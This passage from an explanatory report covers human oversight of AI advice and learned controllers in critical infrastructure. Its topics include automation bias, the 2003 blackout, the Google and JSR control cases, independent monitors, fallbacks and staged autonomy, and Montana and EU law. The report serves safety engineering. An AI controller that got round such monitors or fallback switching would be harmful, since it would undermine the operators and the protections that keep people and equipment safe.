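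This is a problem for advisory roles, because a company has most reason to buy a model that outperforms its staff. It does not refute the case for them, since a utility may accept slightly worse average decisions if people stop the most dangerous ones. But it suggests that people need to be good at the task itself to know when to refuse advice.

### One participant at a grid simulator

Few published experiments examine how working operators in grid, nuclear, rail or air traffic control rooms respond to wrong advice from AI. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a recommender in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, but with only one participant. The tool, an early prototype called ACAT, uses a neural network to suggest how to keep the grid within its limits if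 a line or transformer fails. The participant handled seven simulated problems, each with and without ACAT.

Four of the seven took longer with ACAT. In most of them, the participant also trusted ACAT less than the ordinary operating procedures. ACAT identified places by number, while operators know them by name, so each recommendation needed translating. It also recommended load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers) too often. Operators use this as a last resort, and the participant solved every problem without it.

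The participant's distrust was sometimes unjustified. In one problem with ACAT available, the participant found a set of actions that cleared every violation in a trial run, but left out one action on the main console, confident that it was unnecessary, and some violations remained. In the hardest problem, the usual analysis software failed to find a solution, and the participant cleared all violations only when ACAT was available.

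The experiment was a pilot for an evaluation method, and one person's results cannot establish how operators in general behave. Wenskovitch and colleagues also did not plant wrong recommendations, so they could not measure how often the participant would have followed one.

Better evidence could come from simulator training, which control-room operators already do. The NRC collects data on human performance from controlled experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, from a database of training scenarios, and from studies of novices. If instructors included wrong AI advice in training scenarios, they could count how often crews followed it.

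### The alarms that stopped in August 2003

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, professional operators were misled by a tool that gave no warning. The joint US–Canadian investigation reconstructed the events at FirstEnergy, the utility serving the Cleveland and Akron area of Ohio.

- At 14:14, the control room's alarm software stopped working. It gave no sign of this, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the network was normal.
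- At 14:27, a 345 kV line shared with the neighbouring utility, AEP, tripped and reconnected automatically. AEP phoned about it five minutes later, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm.
- At 14:41, the server running the alarm software failed, and its backup followed at 14:54. Computer staff restarted the servers by 15:08, but did not check with the operators whether the alarms worked. They still did not.
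- At 15:05, another 345 kV line sagged into a tree and tripped, while carrying less than half of its rated load. There was no alarm.
- At 15:32, a third line touched a tree and tripped. The line shared with AEP did the same at 15:41, this time without reconnecting.
- At around 15:42, the operators began to realise that something was wrong with their computers, 88 minutes after the alarms had stopped.
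- Shortly before 16:06, an overloaded line further east tripped, and within minutes the outages spread far beyond Ohio.

When the operators realised they had a problem, they had less than 25 minutes to cut enough demand around Cleveland and Akron to prevent the cascade. They still had to work out which lines they had lost.

This was an omission error like those in the flight simulator, where the instruments showed what the aid had failed to announce. FirstEnergy's other displays still carried data on the lines, and neighbours were phoning with evidence of trouble. Unlike the students, who knew that their aid might miss events, the operators did not know that their alarms had failed. The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but to correct a data error, an engineer there had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the network, and had forgotten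 to switch them back on.

A simple remedy for this kind of failure is to send a test alarm every few minutes and have a separate device alert the operators if one does not arrive. Similarly, a monthly list can show when each transformer was last scored, so that readers do not mistake a stalled model for a healthy fleet. Neither measure helps when the model is running normally and misses a failure.

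### Too many alarms

Adding alarms does not necessarily reduce omission errors. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge them, even if all of them are correct.

At the invented utility, 15 out of 16 flags are false, which may teach planners to ignore them even though they receive only about one a week. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If planners did the same, they would inspect one flagged transformer in 16, and so only 0.2 of the 3.2 transformers a year that the model correctly flags. The model would still detect 80% of failures in every test, even though planners would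 ignore most of its warnings.

Planners may also underestimate the value of the flags. In the earlier example, an inspection finds the fault in only half of the transformers that are about to fail, so inspections confirm about 1.6 correct flags a year. If these confirmations are independent, about one year in five would have none. A planner who knows only that the last 20 inspections found nothing will reasonably conclude that the next is a waste of time, so the list should state that about one flag in 16 is real and that inspections pay for themselves at that rate. Crews should also report what they found to the planner who sent them.

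### Permission to refuse and the ability to do without

An operator with the authority to refuse advice, one of the four conditions for real advice, can override the tool but may still be unable to run the plant without it. Before the 2003 blackout, operators were free to act, but without alarms they did not know what was happening.

Skills decline at different rates when people stop using them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots still handled the controls mostly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. These mental tasks are closer to what a control-room operator would have to do without an advisory tool.

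There is also some evidence that AI can erode professional skill fairly quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, covers four Polish centres where doctors began using AI to detect growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Examining images is also quite different from running a grid, but the participants were experienced professionals doing their normal work.

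Planners at the invented utility may ignore the list, but they will have little other information to guide them if they have stopped reading laboratory reports on transformer oil and the utility has not replaced its retired inspectors. To test whether planners can manage without the list, the utility can withhold it for a month, ask them to choose inspections from the raw records, and compare their choices with the hidden list and with what the crews find. Scheduled inspections continue during the test, and an engineer who can see the list should send a crew to any flagged transformer that the planners leave out.

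### Which countermeasures work

The obvious ways to reduce these errors have worked poorly. Skitka's second experiment tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, with an aid that again made six errors of each kind. Some participants were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither requiring checks, showing the prompt, nor adding a second person to help monitor the system significantly reduced either kind of error. Requiring two people to sign each decision may therefore add less protection than it appears to, particularly if both rely on the same screen.

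Training about automation bias itself had more effect. Students who learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This training is cheap enough to be worth doing, but it is not sufficient, because students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and the training did not reduce omission errors.

Experiencing an aid's failures may work better than being warned about them. In a simulated process-control task, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of automated decision aids*) let some participants encounter failures of an aid while they were learning to use it. These participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. The experience reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. The participants were engineering students, so a utility should test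 the method on its own crews.

Asking for the person's judgement first also has some support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting AI advice, including having them decide before seeing it. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations of the advice, but people liked them less. The participants were online volunteers making decisions about food. For the transformer model, planners could pick the ten transformers that worry them most before opening the list. This is the most promising measure against omission errors, because it makes planners look at unflagged transformers. It would be impractical for an operator with 90 seconds to respond.

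The evidence for displaying uncertainty is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well human-AI combinations performed between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that did not. A confidence figure could even do harm if it is high for a fault that is new to the model. Showing known defects in the data is still sensible because it gives people something specific to check.

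Planted errors are useful mainly for measurement. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals the test. Both this method and Bye's idea of mixing bad advice with good are too risky to use with live recommendations in a control room. A simulator or an exercise with altered copies of old lists is safer, although people may be more alert when they know it is an exercise.

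There is little direct experimental evidence that drills without the tool reduce automation bias. The case for them is that they exercise the skills that the pilots in the 747 simulator had begun to lose, and that they show whether a crew could manage a real failure. A utility should probably start by exposing operators to the tool's failures during training and having them make their own judgement before they see its advice. It can then use planted errors and drills to check whether either measure is working.

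### What to record

Many companies would record only the override rate, the share of recommendations that people refuse. The invented results below show why this is not enough. Two crews each go through 60 simulator cases. The tool gives correct advice in 20, gives wrong advice in 20, and fails to report a real problem in 20.

| Rate | How to calculate it | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Recommendations refused / all recommendations | 20/40 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
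| Wrong advice followed | Wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations | 2/20 = 10% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Good advice refused | Correct recommendations refused / all correct recommendations | 2/20 = 10% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Unreported problems missed | Problems that neither tool nor crew noticed / all problems the tool did not report | 6/20 = 30% | 12/20 = 60% |

The crews have the same override rate, but Crew B judges the advice no better than chance. The last rate needs its own cases because the crew has no recommendation to refuse. Some simulator cases should also have no advice and no problem, so that a crew cannot do well by raising an alarm every time.

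With only twenty cases, Crew A's true rate of following wrong advice could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 10%, operators would have to reject 29 wrong recommendations in a row. A control room with ten operators could reach that number in a year if each were given three planted errors, but the result would describe the group rather than each person.

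Records from real work are less complete because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. A utility can still log each recommendation, the response, the response time, and whether the person checked any other evidence. After a failure, it should record whether the tool gave a warning, whether anyone rejected it, and, if there was no warning, whether other available evidence pointed to the problem. A run of approvals, each made within a few seconds, is a cause for concern even if nothing has gone wrong.

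The owner should compare the simulator rates with the rate the safety analysis assumes. If the analysis assumes that operators will stop nine out of ten dangerous recommendations, Crew A's results are consistent with that but do not prove it. Crew B's results contradict it, and the owner should stop counting that crew's review as a safeguard until its results improve.

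## When AI systems have been given control

An owner who cannot rely on operators to catch wrong advice can train them better or use other safeguards. Google and the Japanese chemical company JSR have each taken the second approach for one narrow task, though mainly to save their operators work. Their software controls the equipment directly, and much of the protection comes from limits, fallback controllers and shutdown systems that don't need a person to judge each action.

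### Data-centre cooling at Google

Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind began in 2016 with software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. DeepMind claimed that this cut the cooling bill by 40%, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives about the same figure for the cut in energy use.

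The operators learned some useful habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). In August 2018, Google announced that the software was controlling the cooling at several data centres itself.

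Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination that would use the least energy within safety constraints. It sends those settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them before applying them.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Three apply before an action: the software discards settings it has low confidence in, operators can always override it, and two separate systems check each action, one in the cloud and one on site. While the software is in control, it stays in constant communication with the site and is continuously monitored for violations of the constraints. If there is a violation, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer is gradual to avoid sudden changes.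 The rules that previously ran the cooling remain available as a backup.

The on-site check is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because it applies its own limits to whatever the cloud sends, including an attacker's commands. The confidence estimate is weaker protection, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong output in conditions its training didn't cover.

Energy savings were 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Google measured this itself by comparing energy used per unit of cooling with past performance. The published graph shows a twelve-month average, which should remove most seasonal effects, but the figures could still include savings from any equipment upgrades in that period.

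Direct control therefore seems to have saved less energy than advice, although the two figures may not have the same baseline. Gamble and Gao explain that they deliberately restricted the software to a narrower range of settings, giving up some energy savings. The change mostly saved Google's operators time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller savings, of about 9% and 13%, from DeepMind and Google's later live trials at two other facilities.

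### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. A column at one of JSR's plants had to separate two substances that boil at similar temperatures, keep the liquid at the right level, and use as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt it by suddenly changing the air temperature. The usual automatic controllers could not control the column well enough, so experienced operators set the valves by hand, day and night.

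JSR and the automation company Yokogawa replaced the manual work with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Yokogawa (2022) describes how they prepared for the trial:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the software learned to control the column there.
2. They ran the trained model on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred.
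3. They ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory.
4. They connected it to the plant's existing control system, kept the existing interlocks (which block an operation unless set conditions are met), and planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

The plant's control system also worked with separate emergency-shutdown and fire-protection systems. The project took 18 months. The model controlled the column for the last 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to the two companies, staff only had to monitor the column and all the product was fit for sale.

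The 35-day trial provided a lot of evidence about product quality, which the plant could measure continually, but very little about rare dangerous events. If dangerous events occur at random and none occurred in the trial, the true rate could still be as high as 31 a year, at 95% confidence (3.0 × 365 / 35). A full year without an event would lower that limit only to about three a year. To show a rate below one in ten years, the plant would have to run for 30 years without an event.

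The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller had run for almost a year without problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that the same model still worked after changes to the plant during the shutdown. Maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. This figure doesn't include steam used elsewhere in the plant.

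A more recent installation is closer to critical infrastructure. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language models. Engineers again trained them in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power, and it needed much less manual intervention. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

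All of these figures come from companies that own or sell the systems. A company that switched off such a controller would have little reason to announce it, so published cases probably overstate how often learned control succeeds.

### Why a relay is a different case

A transformer's differential relay typically trips within a few hundredths of a second, without human approval, and its logic is fixed. A technician can inject a test current and check that the relay trips at the set value, and it will trip at the same value next year unless a part fails or someone changes the setting. A learned controller has no single value to test, so it differs from the protection that people sometimes cite when arguing that AI should also be able to act without approval.

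The relay and the learned controllers also do different jobs. Google's software makes a decision every five minutes, which is about 10,000 times as long as a relay takes to act. It is meant to save energy, while other systems keep the site safe. JSR's controller likewise did not take over the emergency shutdown. Neither case is evidence that a trained model could replace a relay.

The companies had other advantages that many utilities would lack. Both processes change slowly enough for a second system to correct a bad setting, and the companies could fall back on the old rules or experienced operators. The results were easy to measure within hours. An ordinary mistake might spoil a batch or leave a server room warm, and most of the loss would fall on the company that chose to take the risk. If a power company made a similar choice, its customers would bear much of the loss.

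### How to bound a learned controller

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents three designs for making AI safer, taken from a draft of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

A supervisor can restrict the model to a safe subset of actions. The simplest version is a fixed output limit, such as a minimum number of running fans. A fixed limit is easy to test, but a setting that is safe in March may not be safe in a heatwave. The supervisor can also recalculate the safe subset as conditions change, which gives the model more freedom but makes the supervisor harder to test.

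The second design has a backup that uses no AI. An independent monitor switches control to the backup when it detects unsafe conditions. The backup can be less efficient than the model, but it must be safe. For some equipment, the backup can simply do nothing.

If engineers have neither safe limits nor a backup, the remaining option, and the weakest of the three, is to run several models and compare their outputs. Suppose two models each make a wrong decision in 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If a fifth of each model's errors come from something they share, such as gaps in the training data, both are wrong in about 1.2%. Egawa and Mariani recommend using different teams, data, sensors and types of AI, which should reduce shared errors, though nobody can be sure by how much. When two models disagree, engineers still need another way to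 determine which is right.

All of these designs need separate protection behind them. Markussen and colleagues explain that safety standards do not let an owner assume that a control function fails dangerously less than once in ten years unless it was developed to a safety integrity level (SIL). If an operator is the only barrier, and the operator's response is given the usual tenfold reduction, the owner can claim no better than one dangerous event in 100 years. Reaching one in 10,000 years takes another hundredfold reduction, which an automatic trip at SIL 2 can provide if it is independent of both the controller and the operator.

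A manual override is not an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI, because one fault can disable both. Shutting down is not always safe. A drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters must keep holding it if the main controller fails, so it needs a second controller as well as a stop button. Markussen and colleagues point out that introducing AI may force an owner to replace a manual trip with an automatic one, which requires more sensors and more complicated logic. The owner should include these additions in the cost of the AI.

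### A monitor that switches in time

Suppose the invented utility wants a learned controller to run the fans and oil pumps on one transformer to save electricity. This controller is separate from the failure model, whose scores must not be used to change cooling. If the learned controller fails, the old controller takes over and switches on every fan. A thermal relay disconnects the transformer if the oil reaches 105 °C.

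The monitor has to switch to the old controller early enough to keep the oil below 105 °C. On the worst day the engineers plan for, with full load and the fans off, the oil warms by 0.5 °C a minute. The monitor takes a reading every five minutes and switches only after two high readings in a row, which can take up to 10 minutes. The fans need another 2 minutes to reach full speed. The oil then warms by a further 4 °C because the windings are hotter than the oil around them. The monitor's sensor may also read 2 °C too low.

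Highest safe switching temperature = 105 − (0.5 × 12) − 4 − 2 = 93 °C

If an engineer considered only the relay and chose 98 °C, seemingly leaving a margin of seven degrees, the relay would trip on the worst day before the fans had cooled the oil. The transformer would be safe, but its customers might lose power, even though the monitor and the old controller had both worked as designed. If the monitor took a reading every minute, the delay before full cooling would fall from 12 minutes to 4, and the switching temperature could rise to 97 °C.

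A low switching temperature does little harm here, because an unnecessary switch uses only some electricity for the fans. The utility could start at 90 °C and raise the limit later. An unnecessary switch would do more harm if the backup were a tired operator or a controller that spoiled the product.

This monitor would not protect against some problems. If the learned controller let the oil run at 90 °C every afternoon instead of 78 °C, neither the monitor nor the relay would react. Engineers often assume that insulation ages twice as fast for every 6 °C rise, so it would age about four times as fast during those hours. The utility therefore also needs a limit on how long the oil may stay hot. If the fans lose their power supply, the old controller cannot start them either, leaving only the relay as protection. A short circuit inside the tank happens too fast for any handover between controllers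 to help.

Like any layer of protection, the monitor also needs its own sensor, separate from the learned controller's.

### What TR 5469 and TS 22440 cover

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a non-AI safety function that protects AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design a safety function. The Google, JSR and Aramco cases are closest to the second.

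The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged in 2024, also sorts uses of AI into levels:

- Level A is AI inside a safety-related system. At A1 it can make automated decisions, as when a trained model trips a breaker. At A2 it cannot, for example because it only helps with diagnostics.
- Level B is AI that engineers use only while developing a safety-related system. It divides into B1 and B2 in the same way.
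- Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
- Level D is AI outside the safety function that cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two well enough.

The learned fan controller would be at level C. It has no connection to the thermal relay, but it can increase how often the relay has to trip. Suppose the relay fails to trip 1 time in 1,000. If the old controller lets the oil reach 105 °C once in 50 years, the oil passes that limit without a trip once in 50,000 years. If the learned controller lets it happen once a year, the oil passes the limit without a trip once in 1,000 years, even though the relay is the same. The monthly failure list would be at level D as long as nobody relies on it in a safety analysis.

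TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I AI under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to make up for the gap. No such set of methods is known for Class III. Most of the difficulty with neural networks is deciding whether they belong in Class II or III. A utility can avoid much of that difficulty by keeping the network at level C or D and basing the safety claim on the monitor and relay.

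TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, Part 1 will contain requirements for the same three situations, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. On 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a utility should not yet accept a supplier's claim that it complies with the complete specification.

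### From silent trial to bounded control

A utility can start with advice and move to control in stages. The table shows four possible stages for the fan controller, with invented limits.

| Stage | Who sets the fans | Evidence needed to move on | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The old controller. The model's settings go only to a log. | A year of logs that includes a heatwave; no proposal outside the limits; sensible proposals when engineers replay past faults | A new model version or sensor restarts the trial. |
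| Advice | An operator, who may use the model's proposal | Oil temperature within 2 °C of the model's prediction when operators follow it; a reason for each refusal | Engineers find that operators were right to refuse more than one proposal in ten. |
| Approved action | The software, after an operator accepts | Six months with every command carried out as approved; the monitor switches in time in every planted fault | A command differs from the one the operator approved. |
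| Bounded control | The software, within fixed limits | To stay at this stage: yearly fault tests, and drills in which the crew runs the fans without the model | The relay trips on temperature, the monitor switches more than twice in a month, or the crew fails a drill. |

A silent trial is safe, but it can't show what the model's actions would do. The recorded temperatures result from the old controller's settings, so the savings are only an estimate until somebody applies the model's settings. At JSR, a simulator and the operators' judgement partly made up for this limitation.

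The third stage tests the connection between the software and the equipment. Neither Google nor Yokogawa describes such a stage, and a company with good simulators may not need one. The planted faults are better evidence than a long series of approvals, and engineers can run them on a test bench.

During the last stage, the utility should alternate weekly between the learned controller and the old one for a few months. This measures the savings more fairly than a comparison with earlier years, when the weather and the load were different. It also keeps the old controller in working order.

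When the model has to step back, the monitor immediately hands control to the old controller, without waiting for anyone's decision. An engineer then decides which stage the model should return to. The software should never take control back by itself, because the fans could then alternate between two controllers for hours.

Retraining is harder to fit into this scheme. Google's savings rose from 12% to 30% while the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to over 80 million, so the improvement that makes learned control attractive may depend on changing the model repeatedly. If the safety claim rests on the model's own record, each new version has to build that record from the start. A new version needs only a short silent trial and a repeat of the fault tests if the claim rests instead on limits, a monitor and a relay that all stay the same. Gamble and Gao planned to widen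 the limits after good results, but under this second approach the owner would first need new evidence for the wider range.

### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires none of these steps when AI controls critical infrastructure. It requires a company that lets a "critical artificial intelligence system" control a critical facility, in whole or in part, to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's for AI risk. The Act also names "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

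The Act requires the company to develop the policy "after deploying the system" and sets no deadline. This is the wrong order for a learned controller, because the engineers must choose the limits and test the fallback before the software first moves a valve.

An earlier version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was much closer to what Google and JSR did. The amended text shows that the bill originally required companies to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Companies also had to review and test a fallback plan every year and consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause. Legislators removed these requirements before the bill passed, a change that MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes as a softening of the rules.

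The remaining duty may cover few systems. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits critical AI to systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one, but does not define "consequential decision". It excludes AI intended for a "narrow procedural task" or for preparatory work before a consequential decision. The owner of the fan controller could argue for the first exclusion, and the owner of the monthly failure list could argue for the second, if the duty applied to advice.

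The Act mainly limits state and local restrictions on the lawful use of computing, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the Act lists only the development of a risk management policy. Other interests can still qualify, so a Montana agency could try to require a shutdown capability, though it would have to show that the requirement was necessary to protect the public. Until an agency does so, a utility in Montana that wants a working off switch has to require one in its own contracts and intended-use statements.

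## How European law treats the boundary

Montana's Act leaves it to utilities to write an off switch into their contracts. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems and few for most others. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. For the invented transformer model, the supplier is the provider and the utility is the deployer.

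### Purpose, misuse and safety component

The Act's term for intended use is "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines it as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this use in promotional or sales materials and statements, as well as in the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

The utility's own intended-use statement is not on that list. If the supplier promises in its brochure that the model will prevent transformer explosions, the utility cannot change the model's legal class by writing a more modest statement for its planners. It should get the supplier to put the same limits in the supplier's documents.

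Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The part about human behaviour is close to the wording in the machinery standard ISO 12100. The part about other systems covers the engineer who connects the transformer scores to load-management software.

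Under the 2024 wording of Article 3(14), a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software qualifies even if the provider describes its purpose as saving fuel, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

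*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition in July 2026. According to its recital 7, the old wording was unclear and risked putting too many systems in the high-risk class. A system now fulfils a safety function if its purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems that serve only to assist users, optimise performance or automate work do not fulfil a safety function. The provider's description therefore matters even more than before. Recital 7 does not discuss the test based on failure, so a supplier should still work out what harm its model could do by failing.

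### The entry for critical infrastructure

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law covers and that needs a third-party assessment. Article 6(2) applies if the system has a use listed in Annex III. Point 2 of the annex lists AI systems intended as safety components in operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying electricity, gas, heat or water. It does not list railways or civil aviation, but AI systems in those sectors may still be high-risk under Article 6(1).

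The main guide to this entry is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, counts three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- Its provider intends it as a safety component.
- The use concerns one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
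- The organisation using it is a "critical entity", which means that a member state has identified it as critical under a separate directive on resilience.

The last condition depends on whether the buyer is a critical entity, which the supplier may not know. The same model could be high-risk at one utility but not at another. A critical entity does not have to reveal its status to suppliers, because it can require compliance with the rules for high-risk systems when it buys.

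Most disputes will concern the first condition. The Commission would count a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, through one of six functions:

1. It detects situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage.
2. It detects a need for maintenance or inspection which, if nobody acts on it, may directly endanger the infrastructure and cause physical harm or damage.
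3. It prevents harm, for example by blocking a start-up when it detects abnormal behaviour.
4. It controls or limits harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs.
5. It mitigates the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop.
6. It controls or supervises another system that performs a safety function.

The first two functions do not require the system to act on the equipment, so a purely advisory system can be a safety component. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise are not safety components, nor are those used only for cybersecurity. An assessor should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

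The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

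The draft is therefore still the best guide, but it predates the new definition of a safety component by seven weeks, and the final version will have to account for that change. The change may matter more for products than for infrastructure, where the Commission's reading was already fairly narrow. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes the draft's reading of "safety component" for products as expansive, with systems that monitor maintenance requirements among the examples.

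### When an exclusion has no effect

According to the European Commission, a supplier cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class by writing "Not for safety-related use" in its terms of service if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote such uses. For example, the exclusion would fail if the transformer model's terms contained that line but its brochure showed a control room averting a fire.

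If a supplier presents a product with many uses, such as a language model, as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A company that sells such an assistant to control rooms therefore has to state the limits on its use clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

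This rule is sensible, since a one-line exclusion is easy to write and every supplier would otherwise include one. A phrase such as "decision support only" achieves little, because it describes the tool's relation to its user without excluding any particular use, and the draft's own examples include decision support that is high-risk. A consistent exclusion does help to determine the purpose. For the transformer model, "Not for use as a reason to postpone an inspection" would be a good one if it were followed consistently in the manual, the contract and what the sales staff told customers.

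### Whether the examples agree

The Commission illustrates its reading with examples, which it also publishes on its web page *Critical Infrastructure*. The table lists the examples closest to advisory systems.

| Example | High-risk? | Explanation in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of grid anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It concerns critical functions. |
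| Detection of grid anomalies that a human operator checks | No | It only enriches decision-making. |
| Warning of outages, sent to the grid control centre | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. |
| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently. |
| Predictive maintenance for roads | No | It is one precaution among several, and the system can function without it. |
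| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component. |
| Recognition of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | If it failed, nobody might notice the danger before a collapse. |
| Patrol robots in heating plants | No | They can only detect problems. |

The two anomaly detectors look almost identical, but the high-risk one informs live decisions about critical functions, whereas the draft describes the other partly as a basis for future improvements. This probably explains why they are classified differently. The human check doesn't distinguish them, because the high-risk detector also leaves the decision to people.

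That explanation fails for the outage warning. An operator who receives one may switch loads immediately, which is a live decision about load distribution. The draft still classifies the tool as not high-risk, because the warning is one of a range of safety measures and is not essential.

The same reason can reconcile the gas pipeline example with the second safety function. A missed maintenance need is a direct danger only if nothing else prevents the harm, and the pipeline has safety systems that work without the model. This suggests a rule that the draft does not state but that fits most of its examples: a tool is a safety component if its silent failure could physically harm people or damage property and no independent safeguard would prevent it. Under this rule, the bridge monitor is high-risk and the pipeline tool is not. The classification of the two grid detectors depends on what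 other protection the grid has, which the draft does not specify.

The draft excludes the patrol robots because they can only detect, although detection is the first function on its own list. The robots may well belong outside the class for a different reason, such as the plant also having fixed fire and gas alarms.

The road-maintenance tool raises a similar difficulty. One reason for excluding it is that the infrastructure can function without it. But Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure does not need to function. The draft even counts this in favour of high-risk status for the bridge monitor, which it compares to an emergency button. An assessor should ask whether the road, pipe or grid can run safely without the tool, not whether it can run at all.

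The Commission is right that a false outage warning creates no outage, but it does not discuss missed warnings. The generator example in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC has the same omission. A missed warning is harmless only if operators keep watching their other displays, and the 2003 blackout shows that they may not.

### The class of the transformer model

The transformer model is an AI system under the Act because it infers predictions from its input data, and it is used in electricity supply. If the utility is a critical entity, the model's risk class depends on whether the model is a safety component.

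There is a good case that the model performs a safety function. It detects a need for inspection, which is the second safety function, and the draft's example of this function is a system that detects worn parts. A transformer can explode, and its failure destroys valuable property even if nobody is nearby.

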